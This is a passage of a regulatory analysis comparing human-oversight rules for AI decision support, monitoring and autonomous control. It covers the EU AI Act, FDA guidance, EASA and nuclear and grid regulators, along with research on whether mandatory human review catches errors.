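| (d) Decide not to use it, or override it | Make a different diagnosis | Dismiss an alert, or treat a patient who has none | Switch to conventional control |
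| (e) Intervene, or stop it in a safe state | Close the program | Switch it off once someone else is watching the patients | Cut off the fuel before the turbine reaches a dangerous speed |

These duties fit decision support best, and duty (b) specifically mentions systems that give people information or recommendations. But duty (b) covers only over-reliance, and the Act has no equivalent duty on under-reliance, which was the more common problem in several experiments with clinicians.

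A monitor is easy to stop, but doing so can be unsafe, as the silent alarms in Ohio showed. The duty to detect faults is therefore the most important part of Article 14 for a monitor, and a stop button adds little.

A fast controller may act before a person can step in, which is why a stop button couldn't save the turbine in the earlier example. Article 14 sets no time limit for stepping in, but a strict regulator could still object that nobody can oversee such a system "effectively". Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* page reproduces a more useful idea from the Act's preamble, that systems should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints they cannot override. A limit on how fast the AI can open the valve would be one such constraint. The preamble helps courts interpret the Act but doesn't create duties by itself.

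*EU AI Act human oversight* explains that Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority is easy to overlook, as the operators' phone calls at the Japanese chemical plant showed. The Act also requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, which deployers generally have to store for at least six months.

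The strictest rule in Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies only to AI that identifies people remotely from features such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The rule doesn't cover AI in hospitals or power plants, and the Act has no equivalent for a cancer diagnosis.

### When the EU duties apply

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus delayed them just in time. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, it entered into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates, which still stood in early October:

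- 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists in its Annex III, which include safety components in electricity supply and road traffic management.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws in section A of Annex I, which originally included medical devices.

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices out of section A, which would stop Article 14 from applying to them directly.

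The duties generally apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. Cuatrecasas notes that the amendment clarified which systems qualify for this grace period. In 2030, a hospital could therefore be using a diagnostic tool that never had to comply with Article 14 alongside a newer one that did.

Article 14 doesn't apply directly to aircraft and cars because they come under section B of Annex I. The EU has to work the article's requirements into the separate rules for each industry.

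### When American decision support escapes device rules

In the US, some decision support software isn't legally a medical device at all. Congress created this exemption in 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets it. The software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a signal or pattern from a sensor system.
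2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support a health professional, or give them recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations.

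The first criterion excludes most of the AI that radiologists use, even when a radiologist checks every result. The third criterion excludes software for patients. None of the criteria mentions AI, so they apply equally to a simple programmed rule and a neural network.

The fourth criterion is the closest to a rule about oversight. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the guidance, has a useful example of how software can fail it. The program reads a patient's records, including the latest mammography report, and lists options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and the doctor has plenty of time. It is nevertheless a device, for three reasons:

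- The doctor can't tell which information from the record it used.
- The doctor can't tell whether the developers tested it on separate data, or whether those patients resembled this one.
- The doctor can't tell which factors led to the recommendation.

The FDA also applies something like the time condition for stepping in. It doesn't accept that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. Small changes in purpose or input can therefore change a product's legal status:

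| FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates it as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart attacks and similar events | Predicts such an event within the next 24 hours |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms and medical history | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Drafts a summary and diagnosis from a radiologist's findings | Also analyses the scan |
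| Recommends care for chronic back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury |

Monitoring software almost never qualifies for the exemption. The FDA's examples of devices include an alarm for sepsis or stroke, software that checks hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings for signs that a patient is getting worse, and software that checks glucose readings every 30 minutes. A warning about a dangerous drug combination can be exempt, but it normally appears when a doctor is prescribing, so it is decision support rather than continuous monitoring. Autonomous control can't qualify either, because the exemption covers only recommendations to a professional.

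The FDA's list of AI devices omits some decision support software, because exempt software doesn't need authorisation, but it omits hardly any legally marketed monitors or controllers. Decision support therefore probably makes up a larger share of AI in American medicine than it does of the list.

### What changed in 2026

The FDA revised its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and made a small correction on 29 January. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) calls the changes helpful but not a fundamental deregulation.

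The main change affects software that gives a single recommendation. Under the 2022 guidance, software generally had to offer a list of options, even if only one made sense. The FDA still thinks the law requires this, but it no longer intends to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The agency hasn't explained how a developer should decide what is clinically appropriate.

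The change moves the boundary from level 3 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer narrows the options, to level 4, where it suggests one. A doctor given one suggestion can simply accept it instead of having to choose from a list. But padding a list with bad options wouldn't make anyone safer.

The FDA also moved its objection to time-critical software from the third criterion to the fourth, which makes more sense because the problem is the lack of time to check the output. Such software is still a device, and the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical". The guidance mentions AI as one of the methods a developer might need to describe, but it doesn't explain how a chatbot for doctors could meet the criteria, so Covington is nearly right to call it silent on AI.

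Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) criticises the FDA for basing its reasoning about automation bias on a single article from 2004. The agency claims that the bias increases when people have to act urgently. Newer evidence on time pressure, from the experiment with pathologists, is less clear-cut. However, the rule doesn't depend on this claim, because a doctor who has no time to read the basis of a recommendation can't review it, whatever their biases.

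A more serious weakness is that the exemption depends mainly on what the software is designed to let doctors do. A busy doctor may not read a product's sources even if it displays them and leaves plenty of time for review. Doctors who do read them can still be misled, as the CORA study suggests. The FDA suggests some developers may need to test usability, but doesn't ask them to measure how many wrong recommendations doctors catch.

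### Risk by action and consequence

The FDA has begun to consider a different approach for generative AI, which produces text or other content instead of choosing from fixed outputs. It announced a discussion paper on 18 August, with comments due by 19 October (FDA, 2026). Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the FDA's paper is neither guidance nor policy.

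The FDA's discussion paper rates software on two scales. The first is how independently the software acts, with four levels: giving information, directing a person towards an action, acting under supervision and acting alone. The second is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples. Software that advises people whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high, even though it only gives advice. An AI that prescribes antibiotics by itself for a confirmed throat infection ranks below one that starts emergency stroke treatment by itself.

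This is better than a single ranking by autonomy, because bad advice can do more harm than a bad automatic action. The FDA also proposes to judge how directive an output is by its substance, so a chatbot that tells someone to change their insulin dose wouldn't avoid scrutiny by adding "talk to your doctor". For software that carries out several steps by itself, one proposed test is whether it pauses for a person before an irreversible action.

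Another question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the manufacturer monitors it closely afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, but it also sells regulatory services to the manufacturers that would benefit. Monitoring after sale can catch problems that no trial would find, but the record of device incidents is a reason for caution because harm from advice often goes unnoticed. This approach would be safer if manufacturers were required to have clinicians review a sample of real cases instead of waiting for complaints. Such reviews are one of the options the FDA is considering.

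*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that over the coming year the agency aims to finalise its guidance on AI-enabled devices and draft advice on generative AI. A generative AI device may already be on the market. Innolitics describes UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as a language model that handles the conversation while a fixed protocol determines what happens. The Medical Futurist, however, stated that the agency had authorised no device that uses generative AI. The two sources conflict unless they define such devices differently.

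### Aviation: from assistance to an absent pilot

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has the clearest set of levels. In a paper for the UN's aviation body, EASA defines them as follows (the last column applies the test of the absent person):

| Level | What the AI does | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information automatically, with no direct user and no link to decisions | None of the three |
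| 1: assistance | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | Decision support, or monitoring if it raises alerts |
| 2: cooperation or collaboration | Makes decisions or acts automatically while a person oversees it | Autonomous control |
| 3: advanced automation | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Autonomous control |

Autonomous control begins at level 2, although "cooperation" sounds like decision support. If a level 2 system chooses a new heading and turns the aircraft, the turn goes ahead even if the pilot is looking elsewhere. Levels 2 and 3 differ in whether anyone can correct the turn.

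EASA has moved furthest on levels 1 and 2. It published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. They cover both levels and set requirements for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA designed the rules to carry over the AI Act's high-risk requirements, so much of Article 14 should apply to aviation through them.

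According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the public comment period closed in March 2026 and EASA has not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation. The package does not yet allow an airline to install a learned controller.

Level 3 appears only in a concept paper. EASA (2026) released the latest version for comment until 12 August. That version covers operations in which the person responsible is remote or not present at all. It also adds reinforcement learning, the technique used in the Japanese plant's controller. If no person is present, oversight has to come mainly from design limits, testing and automatic fallbacks.

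Developers seem to find it easier to start at level 1. One finalist in EASA's competition for AI systems helps flight crews organise information and compare options. Its maker told AVweb that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". That accurately describes the role, but a pilot who accepted every option the system recommended would not really be making the decisions.

### Nuclear plants, power grids and industrial controls

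Nuclear regulators have published principles rather than detailed rules for AI. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) included a provisional scale of AI autonomy in its AI strategic plan (2023). At levels 1 and 2, AI helps a person decide. At level 3, the machine decides under human supervision, and at level 4, it decides without human intervention. In a joint 2024 paper, the Canadian, British and American regulators considered both how independently an AI system acts and what would happen if it failed.

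The schemes agree quite closely on where the boundaries are:

| Scheme | Person decides | Machine acts under supervision | Machine acts with little or no supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| NRC | Levels 1 and 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| FDA's discussion paper | Information, or direction towards an action | Supervised action | Fully autonomous action |

None of these regulatory schemes has a separate level for monitoring, and neither does Sheridan and Verplank's scale. An alarm usually ends up in the lowest category because it takes no action, even if a missed alarm could be catastrophic. The FDA's older guidance handles this better because it treats a sepsis alarm more strictly than it treats most written advice.

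Existing nuclear rules may restrict AI more than the new principles do. American rules for conventional reactors have long required a licensed operator at the controls during operation. Nobody may use other equipment that could affect the reactor's power without that operator's knowledge and consent. These rules allow automation, such as the conventional automatic controls already in use, but they make an identifiable person responsible for it. A plant that wanted AI to change the power level by itself would have to explain how that person could give meaningful consent.

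Grid rules also predate AI. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes binding standards for the grid, requires certified operators in control rooms. One of its standards requires a separate process that tells operators when their alarm system has failed. Operators in Ohio lacked almost exactly this in 2003. The requirement applies whether or not the alarms use AI, and it addresses the main danger of a monitor more directly than anything in Article 14.

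For industrial plants more generally, the main document is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from American, Australian and other national cybersecurity agencies. Operational technology means the computers and networks that run physical equipment. The agencies advise that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions there. They want a person in the loop for important decisions, systems that fail safely, and staff who keep the skills to work without the AI.

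They also recommend sending data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI permanent access to that network. An adviser or monitor can work this way because a person can read its output on a separate screen, but an autonomous controller has to send commands to the equipment. The security advice therefore favours advisers and monitors even when a controller would be more accurate. The advice isn't binding, and the Japanese plant shows that a company can give AI control of two valves while separate interlocks protect the process.

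### Does mandatory human review work?

Almost all these rules rely on people to catch some of the machine's mistakes. Ben Green examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. Some policies ban decisions made without a person, some require that the person be able to overrule the algorithm, and others try to make the person's review meaningful, for example with explanations. Green argued that the evidence supported none of these approaches.

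He also objects that if the presence of a reviewer is enough to make an algorithm acceptable, an agency can adopt a bad one and cite the reviewer as a safeguard. When the algorithm does harm, the reviewer is the obvious person to blame, although others chose the algorithm and set the workload. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The Uber case partly fits this description. Prosecutors charged the operator and not the company, but her own distraction also contributed to the crash.

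Article 14 could have a similar effect. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* predicts that if a system causes harm, it will matter how closely the overseer followed the instructions. A provider could write instructions too demanding to follow during a normal shift, then blame the overseer for not following them. The duty to give overseers enough support should prevent this, but only if regulators check overseers' workloads as well as the instructions.

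*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that better AI is harder to supervise because people trust accurate systems and stop noticing their failures. It says Article 14 ignores this problem, which is a bit unfair because the provision names automation bias. But the Act only requires that people be able to stay aware of the bias, and training didn't fully protect the physicians in Pakistan from planted errors.

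Defenders of human oversight mostly accept this evidence but draw a different conclusion. Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue that oversight can work if the person has the power to change the outcome, knows enough about the situation, can control their own behaviour and has the right intentions. These conditions help identify what went wrong in a particular case. A better stop button would not have helped in the cases above, because the turbine operator has no power to prevent the harm in time, the 737 MAX pilots didn't know what was pushing the nose down, and the Uber operator didn't keep her attention on the road.

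Some evidence from real work also suggests that reviewers can catch errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania who decided which reports of possible abuse to investigate. A technical fault had given some cases the wrong risk score, and the staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. They had other information about the families, which fits the theory that reviewers add most when they have information the AI lacks.

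By contrast, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany and found that participants making hiring and lending decisions were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. They may have had less independent information than the child-welfare staff, and a biased recommendation can look reasonable in each case. Neither study took place in a control room or hospital, and nobody can evaluate how Article 14 works in practice until its duties apply.

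Green proposes requiring organisations to prove, before they use an algorithm, that it suits the task and that people can oversee it as planned. This is a much better rule than requiring a reviewer, though it would cost more. It also allows for cases where human review makes results worse because people overturn too many correct outputs, which a regulator cannot discover if it always insists on review.

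*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests of human oversight, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether it is effective. Uber's test car would have passed a simple checklist because it had an operator, a brake pedal and a camera to record her. For an experiment, a hospital could insert 100 known errors into the AI output for a set of test cases. If doctors corrected 60 of them, the 95% confidence interval for their true correction rate would be about 50% to 69%, enough to reject a claim that they catch 90% of errors. The hospital would also need cases with correct output to measure how often doctors wrongly overturn it.

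Such tests are harder when the AI is a monitor or controller. Testing a monitor would have to include cases where it misses an event or fails itself, and testing a controller would have to measure how long operators take to respond to a fault they aren't expecting. Both tests are possible in a simulator, which airlines and nuclear plants already have.

### Oversight by role

No regulator requires everything in this table. It combines the rules with the failures that experiments and accident investigations have exposed.

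| | Decision support | Monitoring | Autonomous control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The person who makes the decision, plus someone who reviews results across many cases | A named person who receives the alerts, plus a separate check that the monitor works | An independent automatic safeguard for fast errors, and a trained operator for slow ones |
| When | Before acting on the advice, with time to examine the case | At every alert, at intervals when there are none, and after repairs | Before use, continuously during operation, and after every update |
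| With what information | The original evidence, the basis of the advice, and ideally something the AI hasn't seen | The reason for the alert, the raw readings and the state of the sensors | Independent sensor readings, the AI's current action and the time left to step in |
| How the system is stopped | The person disregards the advice or switches the tool off and works without it | Staff switch it off only when another way of watching is in place | The safeguard moves the process to a safe state, or the operator stops the AI without asking permission |
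| What is recorded | The person's first decision, the advice, the final decision and the outcome | Alerts, responses, missed events and periods when the monitor wasn't working | Commands, breaches of limits, takeovers and the software version |
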